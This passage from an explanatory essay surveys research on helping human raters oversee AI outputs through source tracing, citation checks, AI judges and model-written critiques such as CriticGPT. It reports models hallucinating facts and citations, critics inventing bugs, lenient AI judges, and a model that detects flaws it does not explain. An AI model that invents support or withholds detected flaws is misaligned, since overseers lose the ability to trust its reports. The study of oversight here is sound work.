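A separate assistant doesn't have to defend the answer, but it can hide where a claim came from. If the answering model made up a detail that happens to be true, the assistant may find a good source for it, and the rater won't know that the model was guessing. The verdict on that claim will still be right, but the model will look more reliable than it is. The assistant may also find nothing to support a true claim, because it searched badly or changed the claim's meaning while splitting the sentence. Showing the original sentence beside each claim, along with the searches the assistant ran, would help a rater notice both problems.

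An advantage of the 2021 book-summarizing method, as Wu and colleagues point out, is that a person can trace an isolated fact in the final summary through the lower-level summaries to the original text. Tracing the claim about Romeo's poison this way would lead to the right scene and show which round of summarizing introduced the error.

### Did the evidence help?

*Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) reports the kind of comparison that the WebGPT study lacks. Crowdworkers labelled 500 real claims as true, false or in between. Some crowdworkers had only a search bar, while others also had a "brief", which gave them short background information to read first. Professional fact-checkers had already judged the claims, and their verdicts served as reference labels.

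The most useful kind of brief broke the claim into about three questions and answered each from the web. For the claim that the Earth moves closer to the Sun every year, one brief gave the average distance between them, then quoted a report of research suggesting that the Earth and the Sun are pushing each other apart. These briefs raised crowdworkers' accuracy by 10% and cut their average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. Graduate students who volunteered to check 100 claims improved by 4% and were about 20% faster. They had less to gain because they were already more accurate and spent about twice as long on each claim.

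A brief made of a single relevant Wikipedia passage was no better than the search bar alone, probably because many claims combine several facts and one passage rarely covers them all. Briefs compiled by people gave the best results, but those people had worked out the questions from the professionals' own articles, which an assistant checking a new claim would not have. The model-written briefs helped less. About 45% of the crowdworkers who received the best briefs never used the search bar, even though accuracy was lower without it.

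Krishna and colleagues found almost no benefit in a different setting. To test whether raters could find errors, they planted some in 50 clauses from human-written story summaries, by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed these with 50 unchanged clauses. Some raters saw the story with the sentences that matched each clause highlighted.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
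|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by a program | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Better highlights would not have changed much, since even highlights the researchers chose themselves did not change accuracy. Raters were also already 93% accurate without help, which left little room for improvement. The stories averaged only about 5,000 words, and raters who had used highlights in the main study said they needed to read the whole source anyway. They also searched for keywords themselves, especially when a clause was wrong and there was no good passage to highlight. The highlights saved time on the first few clauses, but after that the raters knew the story well enough not to need them.

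The two results are compatible because the crowdworkers had to find their sources on the open web, while the summary raters had the right document and time to read it. A rater who has a 25,000-word play but hasn't read it is somewhere in between, because the source is known but too long to read for every rating. Quotations probably help such a rater more than they helped in the story experiment, but neither study measured this.

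Detailed evidence can also take too much effort to use. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that compared the claims in a model's answer with the claims and evidence in scholarly papers. The 26 researchers trusted the answers less with it than with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, slow responses and a complicated display kept them from using the evidence properly.

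### Tracing claims in long research reports

Many AI products now write long reports with citations. Typically, several copies of one or more models search the web and pass their notes to an "orchestrator", which writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Of the statements that needed a citation, the share adequately supported by their cited sources (citation recall) was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

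Hirsch and colleagues trace each faulty sentence backwards to find where its support was lost. An AI judge copies out every passage in the orchestrator's input that supports the sentence. A program checks that the passages are verbatim, and the judge checks whether together they support the whole sentence. If either check fails, the judge tries again with feedback. Once both checks pass, the judge checks whether the orchestrator carried the citations over correctly. If this step contains no error, the researchers move back to the part of the system that supplied the passage, and continue until they find the error or reach an original web page.

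Claims lacked a supporting source for different reasons in different systems. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, where the writer's notes supported the sentence but the report cited the wrong pages, too few pages or none. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the system often attached an invented statistic to a page that did not contain it. So a rater who opens a citation and finds no support can't tell from that whether the claim is made up. A separate assistant could help by searching the other pages the system read.

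The method gave the same label as graduate students for only 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. There were six possible labels, so in some mismatches the method and the students may have disagreed only about the type of error. Each sentence took the students about 10 minutes. At that rate, a report with 300 claims would take 50 hours, so raters would have to sample claims or let an assistant choose which to check, even with the relevant inputs laid out for them.

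Developers can reduce this work by having the system record its sources as it writes. *ScientistOne* (2026) proposes a standard under which every claim in an AI-written paper must be traceable through a recorded chain to an original source, and it adds an audit to test that chain. *Beyond fabrication* instead checks papers from agents that kept no special record. Its method can therefore be used on existing systems, but it has to work out which result each number came from.

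Keeping the original wording for longer also helps. In AI-Q, short extracts from single web pages had errors 3.8% of the time, while 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several pages had errors. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, citation recall on a set of 50 tasks rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and report quality did not change significantly.

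## What a supporting source proves and what it leaves open

A rater who has followed a claim back to a passage still has several things to settle. Four properties of a sourced output are easy to confuse:

1. The quotation is genuine: its words appear in the source.
2. The quotation supports the claim: if the source is right, the claim is true.
3. The claim is true.
4. The output as a whole is accurate and complete.

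A program can check that a quotation is genuine, but a genuine quotation may not support the claim, so a reader has to compare the claim with the passage. A supported claim can still be false, and checking its truth may also require other sources or other parts of the same one. An output whose claims are all true can still be incomplete, so judging the whole output requires knowing what it should have contained.

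### The Nurse's mistake

Suppose a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* says "Juliet dies of the potion before she can marry Paris." An assistant might offer as evidence Juliet's line just before she drinks it, "What if it be a poison". The line is genuine and is about the right potion, but it doesn't support the claim because Juliet is voicing a fear.

The Nurse's cry on the wedding morning, "My lady's dead", looks like much better evidence, but it supports only the claim that Juliet has died before the wedding, because the Nurse knows nothing about the potion. Still, a rater who also sees the scene where Juliet drinks it would naturally conclude that the potion killed her. In fact, Juliet wakes in the tomb in the last act, finds Romeo dead and stabs herself with his dagger.

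More quotations would make a rater who counts supporting passages more confident in a false claim. Juliet's parents and Paris mourn her in the same scene as the Nurse, and Romeo's servant later tells him that she is dead. Even the friar, who knows the truth, talks of her as dead to keep the secret. An assistant could therefore quote half a dozen characters who agree, but the ones who believe she is dead are all relying on the same lifeless-looking body.

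Suppose the summary instead says that Juliet stabs herself, and every other sentence in it is also true. It could still leave out the secret marriage, so the rater would read about a girl who fakes her death to avoid a wedding without learning that she already has a husband.

A claim can also be true when its citation is bad, as when Menick and colleagues paired correct answers with random sentences. If the sentence about Juliet stabbing herself with the dagger cited the balcony scene, the citation would not support it, but the sentence would still be true.

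### What could settle a claim

How much a link helps depends on how much of the source the rater would need to see.

| What could settle the claim | Example | What a link can do |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | Juliet stabs herself with Romeo's dagger. | Take the rater to the lines that settle it |
| Many passages | The lovers' haste brings about their deaths. | Give examples for the rater to weigh |
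| The whole text | Juliet never tells her parents that she is married. | Refute the claim with one counterexample, but not establish it |
| The whole text | The summary leaves out nothing important. | Nothing, unless someone has already spotted what is missing |

Links help most with claims about events, because the rater can check them by reading a few lines. Even then, a later passage may overturn an earlier one. For example, the claim that Juliet dies of the potion implies that she never wakes up, so the rater can't confirm it from the scene where she drinks it. A careful assistant would follow its quotation with later passages about the same character, including the tomb scene, where Juliet wakes.

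When a claim is about a motive or theme, a quotation shows that the idea occurs somewhere in the text. If the claim is that haste, rather than the feud or bad luck, causes the tragedy in *Romeo and Juliet*, the rater's verdict depends on how they weigh many scenes. An assistant that shows only scenes where characters act hastily would make the claim look stronger than it is.

Links hardly help raters find omissions, because each link starts from a sentence in the output and omitted material has no sentence there. A rater could follow every link in a summary that leaves out the secret marriage and find that each linked passage supports its sentence. To notice the gap, the rater needs help that starts from the play, such as a condensed version of the text, a list of major events, or a critique that identifies the missing scene.

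### Readers who knew the books

*FABLES* (2024) was the first large study in which people judged whether AI summaries of whole books were faithful to the books. To avoid paying people to read, the researchers hired 14 people who had already read recent fiction for pleasure. The 26 books averaged about 121,000 tokens and came out in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models summarized the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims.

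The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They could search the full text and quoted evidence where they found it. They also commented on each summary as a whole. Judging the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, and the annotations cost $5,200 altogether.

| Model | Claims marked faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|
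| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 65% |

These models are old, so the error rates matter less now than the differences between the two columns. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally faithful, but readers complained of omissions much more often with GPT-4 Turbo. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims but drew no more complaints about omissions than GPT-4. A developer who measured only faithfulness would have missed these differences in omissions. The readers didn't list every omission, so the second column probably understates how common omissions were.

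Accuracy per claim also gives too rosy a picture of whole summaries. Only five of the 130 summaries had every claim marked faithful.

The researchers then examined 205 unfaithful claims. The text directly contradicted 37% of them. In one summary, a woman has a brief affair with a doctor, although the book explicitly describes them as married. Refuting another 50% required indirect reasoning. In one of these, a character stirs up tension with a palace servant, but the reader replied that the encounter only showed somebody being protective. The remaining claims were matters of opinion or depended on facts outside the book. Only about 32% of the unfaithful claims concerned events, the kind of claim that links help with most. The largest group, 39%, concerned the state of a character or relationship.

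Even people who knew the books struggled to quote evidence for broad claims. One reader felt that 20 or 30 quotations would fit a single general sentence. Another wrote that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book."

Another test suggests that a good quotation may tell little to someone who hasn't read the book. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to judge 723 claims from seven books and measured its F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. On faithful claims, it scored 0.68 with the quotations that readers had picked, 0.78 with passages from a keyword search and 0.93 with as much of the book as would fit in its input. On unfaithful claims, the scores were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.39. The readers had chosen their quotations knowing the whole story, and the model lacked that context. A rater who hasn't read the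 book also lacks it, but may fill the gaps better than a 2024 model did.

### Newer studies of stories and books

In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that people who have read a book judge from memory and can check only surface details. This criticism applies only in part to the *FABLES* readers, because they could look things up. It still applies in part because nobody can keep every detail of a novel in mind while looking for gaps.

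Deng and colleagues therefore start from the book. They cut 16 recent novels into pieces of about 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4o lists the key facts in each piece at three levels: the central theme, the supporting ideas and the specific details. A model then reads the whole novel and answers a question about one piece of it with a short summary. The evaluator calculates two scores at each level:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{key facts that the summary covers}}{\text{all key facts on the list}}$$

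$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{accurate statements in the summary}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}$$

If a summary has five accurate sentences but covers only four of the ten details on the list, its faithfulness is 100% and its recall is 40%. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worst on the specific details. The automatic scoring agreed with experts more than 90% of the time.

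The list lets a rater check for omissions, since each fact on it is either in the summary or not. But GPT-4o picks the facts from one piece of the text at a time, so it may miss the early clues in a mystery, just as the 2021 chapter summaries could. If it does, the scores won't show that a summary lacks those clues.

*LongNovel*, the 2026 test of AI judges on summaries of fiction, covers eight types of error, including wrong names, wrong numbers, reversed logic and invented events, but it doesn't cover omission. A model could do very well on this test and still be poor at judging whether a summary is complete.

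People who have read every word of a source can still disagree about whether it supports a claim. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025), Subbiah, Kim and colleagues studied summaries of amateur writers' short stories. In one story, "strange figures" take somebody away, and the summary calls them aliens. Many readers find this obvious, but others point out that the story never specifies what the figures are. When three people judged whether each claim was faithful to the story, all three agreed on 73% of the claims in AI summaries and 76% of those in human-written ones, a difference that could be chance.

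Some of the disagreement between raters came from carelessness, but much of it came from claims whose wording went slightly beyond the story. Subbiah and colleagues had a model rewrite these claims to match the text more closely, and agreement rose by 21 percentage points. Raters can judge "the story implies that they are aliens" more easily than "aliens abduct him". An assistant may therefore help more by suggesting narrower wording than by finding another quotation.

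### How often cited pages support research reports

In a research report, each claim may rest on a different web page, and those pages can be wrong. Several recent studies measure only whether the cited pages support the claims. They mostly use AI judges because people would take far too long to check the pages.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on whether each link they cited worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A rater who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages would greatly overestimate how often the sources support the claims.

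These figures are probably too low because of one rule in the study. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, although the citation may have been for only some of them.

More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. If so, citations are least trustworthy in the reports that draw on the most research, which are also the hardest for a rater to check.

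Other studies give similar figures. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial systems in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* and found that cited sources fully supported between 55% (Gemini) and 71% (OpenAI) of the claims attached to them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations in answers to biomedical research questions, all to real papers or trials. The source supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and was the wrong paper in 15.9% (10.6% according to a second AI judge). The support rate is 37% or 84% depending on whether partial support counts, so a support rate means little unless readers know what was counted as support.

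Hirsch and colleagues traced errors back through three systems and found that not all unsupported claims were invented. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked claims from six research agents against all the pages the agents had retrieved, as well as the ones they cited. Between 10% and 15% of the claims had no support on any of these pages. For another 7% to 21%, the cited page did not support the claim but another page did. The 100 tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates should be lower in ordinary reports. Newer models may also cite more accurately than those in any of these studies.

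### AI judges that are too lenient

The support rates are only as reliable as the AI judges that produced them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge used for a set of computer-science questions. They gave 15 researchers 80 claims from AI-written reports, along with excerpts from the cited sources, and asked them to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it.

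The AI judge agreed with the researchers on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of the claims, and on whether a particular citation backed its claim in 75% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the AI judged the claim fully supported and the researcher did not.

These figures imply that, of the 80 claims, the judge accepted about 21 that researchers rejected and rejected about four that they accepted, so its support rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than theirs. Eighty claims is a small sample, and unclear claims from one system, Elicit, caused some of the disagreement. Without those claims, agreement on full support rose to 75%. Other studies use other judges and rules, so subtracting 20 points from all their results would be wrong. Still, an assistant that marks claims as "supported" could make the same kind of mistake, and a rater who looks only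 at the claims it flags would miss the ones it wrongly passed.

### Well-sourced reports that fall short

Checking citations also misses claims without citations. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage on solar panels. One sentence cites a source for record efficiencies in the laboratory, the next attributes them to layered materials without a citation, and a later one states that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. The paper's program traces the sentence about layered materials to the earlier source and checks it against that source. It finds no source for the hurricane claim, which a program that checked only citations would have skipped.

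Han and colleagues also compared the quality of sourcing with the quality of the report on 50 expert-level tasks, using scores out of 10. OpenAI's research system scored 6.97 for the integrity of its information but 4.79 for fulfilling the request. GPT-5.2 without web search scored 2.11 for integrity and 5.54 for fulfilling the request. Good citations are evidently a poor guide to whether a report answers the question. Han and colleagues suggest that gathering many sources can make the question and the argument less clear.

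A more recent test found better coverage. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judge reports against 1,099 criteria that people reviewed and fixed in advance. Of these, 669 concern whether the report answers the question and covers the required material, and 144 concern evidence. ChatGPT's research system, running on GPT-6, scored 93 out of 100 for answering the question. As with the key facts of a novel, these criteria catch only the omissions that their writers thought of.

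### When one source is not enough

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *DeepFact*, that citation checks confuse support by a text with support by the scientific consensus. A cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. For example, a report could accurately cite a small early trial that several larger trials have since contradicted. The rater would find a genuine quotation that fully supports the claim, even though the claim is wrong.

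This is the Nurse's mistake again, but harder to correct. An assistant can find out what happened to Juliet by reading the rest of the play. A scientific literature is much larger and still growing, and its authors may disagree. Huang and colleagues note that checking one claim against it can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds. Support checks are still worth doing, because a claim that its own source doesn't support needs attention whether or not other researchers agree with it. But a rater who finds that the source supports the claim should record it as "supported by its source" rather than "true".

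Expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues had specialists with PhD-level knowledge check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among these, most of them real sentences with errors added. Without help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

The specialists did much better when they had arguments to compare. In each later round, an AI agent challenged the verdicts it disagreed with and gave its evidence, and a specialist decided whether the agent's case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims had reached 90.9%. The agents became more capable from round to round, and the specialists reviewed the claims more than once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the format. Still, the results suggest that a rater can judge claims more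 accurately by weighing a reasoned challenge than by searching a whole field alone.

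## Written critiques that point raters to flaws

A critique can point a rater to something a summary leaves out, which links won't do. For example, a critique of a 116-word summary of *Romeo and Juliet* might read, "The summary never mentions that Romeo and Juliet marry in secret." The rater can then find the wedding in the play, confirm that the summary omits it, and decide whether it is important enough to include in a summary that short.

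Critiques can also be wrong. Suppose the assistant writes, "The summary has Romeo killing Tybalt, but Tybalt survives their fight." A rater who looks up the fight in Act 3 will see that Tybalt dies and reject the critique, but one who trusts it will mark down an accurate sentence that they might have accepted without help. Other critiques are true but unimportant, such as a complaint that the summary leaves out Rosaline. So the rater has to check whether a critique is true and decide how much the flaw matters.

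### The 2022 experiment

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI model to summarize what a passage says about a given topic and to critique such summaries. One passage was a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary of its setting described only a medieval kingdom, and the critique was "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

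To test whether critiques help, the researchers used passages a few pages long that the raters had not seen. For each topic, the model wrote one summary and a person wrote two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. One rater critiqued each summary without help, and another critiqued it with up to eight model-written critiques on screen. Raters had to list as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. Those with help could copy a model's critique into their list and edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the ones they used.

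| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries: share in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Model's summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries: share of intended flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

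Overall, raters with help found about 50% more flaws. They took slightly longer, but only because they had more critiques to write.

The misleading summaries provide the best evidence, because the person who planted each flaw knew what it was and could check whether a rater had found it. On the other summaries, raters might have accepted bad suggestions. The difference between 27% and 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

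The same people judged whether the raters' other critiques were valid. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but raters with help wrote more critiques, so they also wrote more invalid ones. The figures imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions. Raters also found more critical and major flaws, and somewhat more inaccuracies. In one randomly chosen sample, all five of the model's critiques were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". In another sample, the model made the much more useful critique that the article never claimed a Navy ship was moving people away from coronavirus hotspots.

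Saunders and colleagues also varied the amount and kind of help. In an earlier trial, raters found 0.74 flaws per summary on their own, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. Adding supporting quotations to the critiques did not increase the number of flaws found, but it saved raters just under a minute. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

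A researcher who had previously worked with the team thought the critiques helped modestly. He considered the results promising, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work in practice. The task was also fairly easy, since a rater could read the passage and judge the summary in about ten minutes. A rater judging a summary of a whole play has more to gain from critiques, but each critique takes longer to check.

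### CriticGPT and invented flaws

OpenAI's next major test used computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from planted errors:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code and writes a description of it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bug isn't too easy.
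3. The contractor compares several critiques of the code, knowing which bug they should mention.
4. OpenAI uses these comparisons to train a reward model and then CriticGPT, much as it trained ChatGPT.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on ChatGPT's own bugs that an earlier rater had caught. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. Some began with CriticGPT's comments already in the review form and could keep, edit or delete them. Other contractors then compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

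When contractors compared reviews of ChatGPT's own bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews to unassisted people's 63% of the time, and reviews by people using CriticGPT to unassisted people's 60% of the time. People using CriticGPT missed fewer serious problems than people working alone, but they were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself. They mainly helped by removing bad comments. They often deleted CriticGPT's suggestions but seldom added their own, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They still left in some invented bugs, and people working alone reported the fewest.

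One of CriticGPT's reviews contained both useful and unhelpful comments. The code was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", and it checked that a file's path began with that text. CriticGPT correctly flagged this check as insecure, because a folder whose name starts the same way would also pass. It also criticized the code for opening the file only for reading, and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities". A rater without much programming experience could easily take both warnings equally seriously.

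Critics that report more problems catch more real bugs, but they also invent more. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of places in the code that the critique comments on, and λ is a number the developers set. Raising λ favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best ratings for training.

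CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, raters who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

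OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that raters sometimes made mistakes after seeing bugs the critic had invented, and that the work covered only errors a critic could point to in one place. A summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that slightly exaggerates the feud in every sentence would be hard to critique this way, because no single sentence is clearly wrong.

### When a critique is worth reading

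CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that it wasn't suitable for practical use, and describe the reviewer that OpenAI's engineers use instead. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which helps it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. The developers deliberately let it miss some bugs so that engineers would trust its comments. They estimate the value of a comment as

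$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each *C* is a cost. Suppose that a correct critique saves a rater 20 minutes, that checking any critique takes 3 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 5. A critique with a 50% chance of being correct is then worth 4.5 minutes. At 20% it costs the rater 3 minutes, and the break-even point is 32%. A critique that is certainly correct but saves only one minute, such as one about a spelling mistake, loses 2 minutes.

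These numbers are invented. Besides taking up a rater's time, a false critique can lead to a wrong rating if the rater accepts it, and that rating can affect the model's training. Trębacz and colleagues recommend different settings for automatic checks during training, where catching as many errors as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms. But critiques for human raters have to be worth the raters' time even when the ratings are used for training.

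Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a programmer may act on a trivial comment or ignore a correct one.

### Finding flaws and choosing the better output

A reward model learns from which output raters prefer, so a longer list of flaws doesn't necessarily produce better training data. If critiques lead raters to mark down two summaries equally, their choice stays the same. Critiques can also reverse a correct choice. For example, an assistant might report that summary A leaves out the secret marriage and that summary B has four awkward phrases. A rater who counted flaws would choose A, although B is better.

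Saunders and colleagues first tried to measure whether critiques improved comparisons between summaries, using the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the reference label. Human-written critiques brought a rater's choices significantly closer to this reference, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. Critiques also made comparisons faster. Measuring accuracy would have taken far more rating work, so the researchers switched to asking raters to list flaws.

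The reference labels may have hidden some of the benefit. If all five unassisted people overlooked a serious flaw, a rater who noticed it with the assistant's help would count as wrong. Collections of outputs with known flaws, such as *FindTheFlaws* (2025), can help researchers avoid this problem.

McAleese and colleagues tested critiques on difficult programming problems that had objective reference labels. Contractors saw two solutions and had 20 minutes to decide which one was correct, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help. The researchers suspect this was because ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt at finding the bug in the incorrect one.

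Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) also used questions with clear right answers. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, they argue that judging a critique is easier than writing one, because the critique has already identified the important steps. They gave 32 people difficult multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English. People first saw two answers from an AI model. The next stage added two critiques of those answers, and the last added two critiques of the critiques. The researchers used a small and a large version of Qwen2.5.

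| Questions and model | No AI material | AI answers | Answers and critiques | Critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People's accuracy rose most when they saw the model's answers. Adding critiques raised it further in three of the four rows, by 2 to 8 percentage points, and lowered it by 3 points in the fourth. Adding critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three rows and raised it in one. With 64 questions per test, a 3-point difference is two questions. Wen and colleagues consider the results promising, but the evidence that critiques improve people's choices is much weaker than the evidence that they help people list flaws.

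### Where critiques direct attention

Critiques can also draw a rater's attention away from other flaws. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs containing planted errors. The developers worked either alone, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted error. The researchers told them that the complete review was also AI-written, although people had found the errors and GPT-4 had only reworded the comments.

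With GPT-4's review, developers reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 alone. But they typically found half of the planted errors either way. GPT-4's reviews had already mentioned 42% of these errors on average, so the developers added little. They kept most of its comments and focused on the lines it had mentioned, while developers working alone commented on a wider range of lines. Two independent developers rated the extra problems from GPT-4 as less serious, on average, than the planted errors.

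The complete review helped developers report nearly all of the planted errors, but it saved them no time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people an AI review only after they have finished their own. A rater judging the summary of the play would first note any problems in it and then read the assistant's critiques.

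Raters who see the same critique may also give more similar ratings. In a small trial for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to establish an effect, but if sharing a critique does make ratings more similar, raters may all overlook the flaws that the critique omits.

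People can like AI critiques and still notice that they miss things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria, but 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed.

### Flaws that never reach the rater

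A flaw may be missing from the critiques because the assistant didn't detect it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best one, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Newer models may do better.

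Pooling several assistants' critiques would catch more errors but give the rater much more to read. GPT-5.5 alone made about 51 comments per paper, and roughly seven of them matched planted errors. The others may have been correct, because the original papers already had flaws, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. The AI reviewers were given only the altered papers, so they had to work out what a complete paper should contain. An assistant judging a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* can compare it with the play, which should make omissions easier to find.

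A flaw may also be missing because the assistant detects that something is wrong but doesn't explain it. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap as follows:

1. The model writes two summaries on the same topic.
2. To measure detection, the model estimates the probability that each summary has a flaw, and the researchers keep the summary with the lower probability.
3. To measure explanation, the model writes a critique of each summary, a person judges how valid and serious the critiques are, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious one.
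4. Raters judge the quality of the summaries that each method keeps.

Detection selected better summaries than critiques did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. If the model could explain every flaw it detected, the two methods should have done about equally well. Among simpler artificial tasks, detection did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions, partly because the critiques' validity was checked against the right answers.

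The gap doesn't prove that the model found particular flaws and failed to report them. As the researchers point out, the model may instead have recognized the writing style of someone whose summaries often had flaws. McAleese and colleagues also trained a separate model to detect whether code contained a planted bug, and found that critics sometimes caught bugs it missed. In the 10% of cases where the detector was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

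A lack of serious critiques is weak evidence that an output is good. An assistant might estimate a 90% chance that a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* is flawed but criticize only an awkward phrase. A rater who saw only that critique would probably approve the summary. Showing the 90% estimate would warn the rater, though some raters might then defer to it. Developers could instead use the estimate to decide which summaries need a second, more careful reader.

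Training can target detection and explanation separately. *Critique-RL* (2025) does this by training a critic in two stages. Another model uses the critiques to correct its answers. In one example, the critic could detect an error after the first stage, but it didn't give a suggestion that led to the right answer until after the second.

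## Which parts of the assistant's work to show the rater

An assistant that checks a claim can produce search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence estimate. A developer can show the rater all or only some of this. The more of the assistant's conclusions the rater sees, the more the rater's accuracy is likely to depend on whether the assistant is right.

### When help pays

Let *p* be the share of cases that the assistant judges correctly. The average accuracy of raters who have its help is then

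$$A = p\,a_R + (1-p)\,a_W$$

where $a_R$ is their accuracy on cases the assistant gets right and $a_W$ is their accuracy on cases it gets wrong. Let $u_R$ and $u_W$ be the accuracy of unaided raters on the same cases. Help raises average accuracy when

$$p\,(a_R-u_R) > (1-p)\,(u_W-a_W)$$

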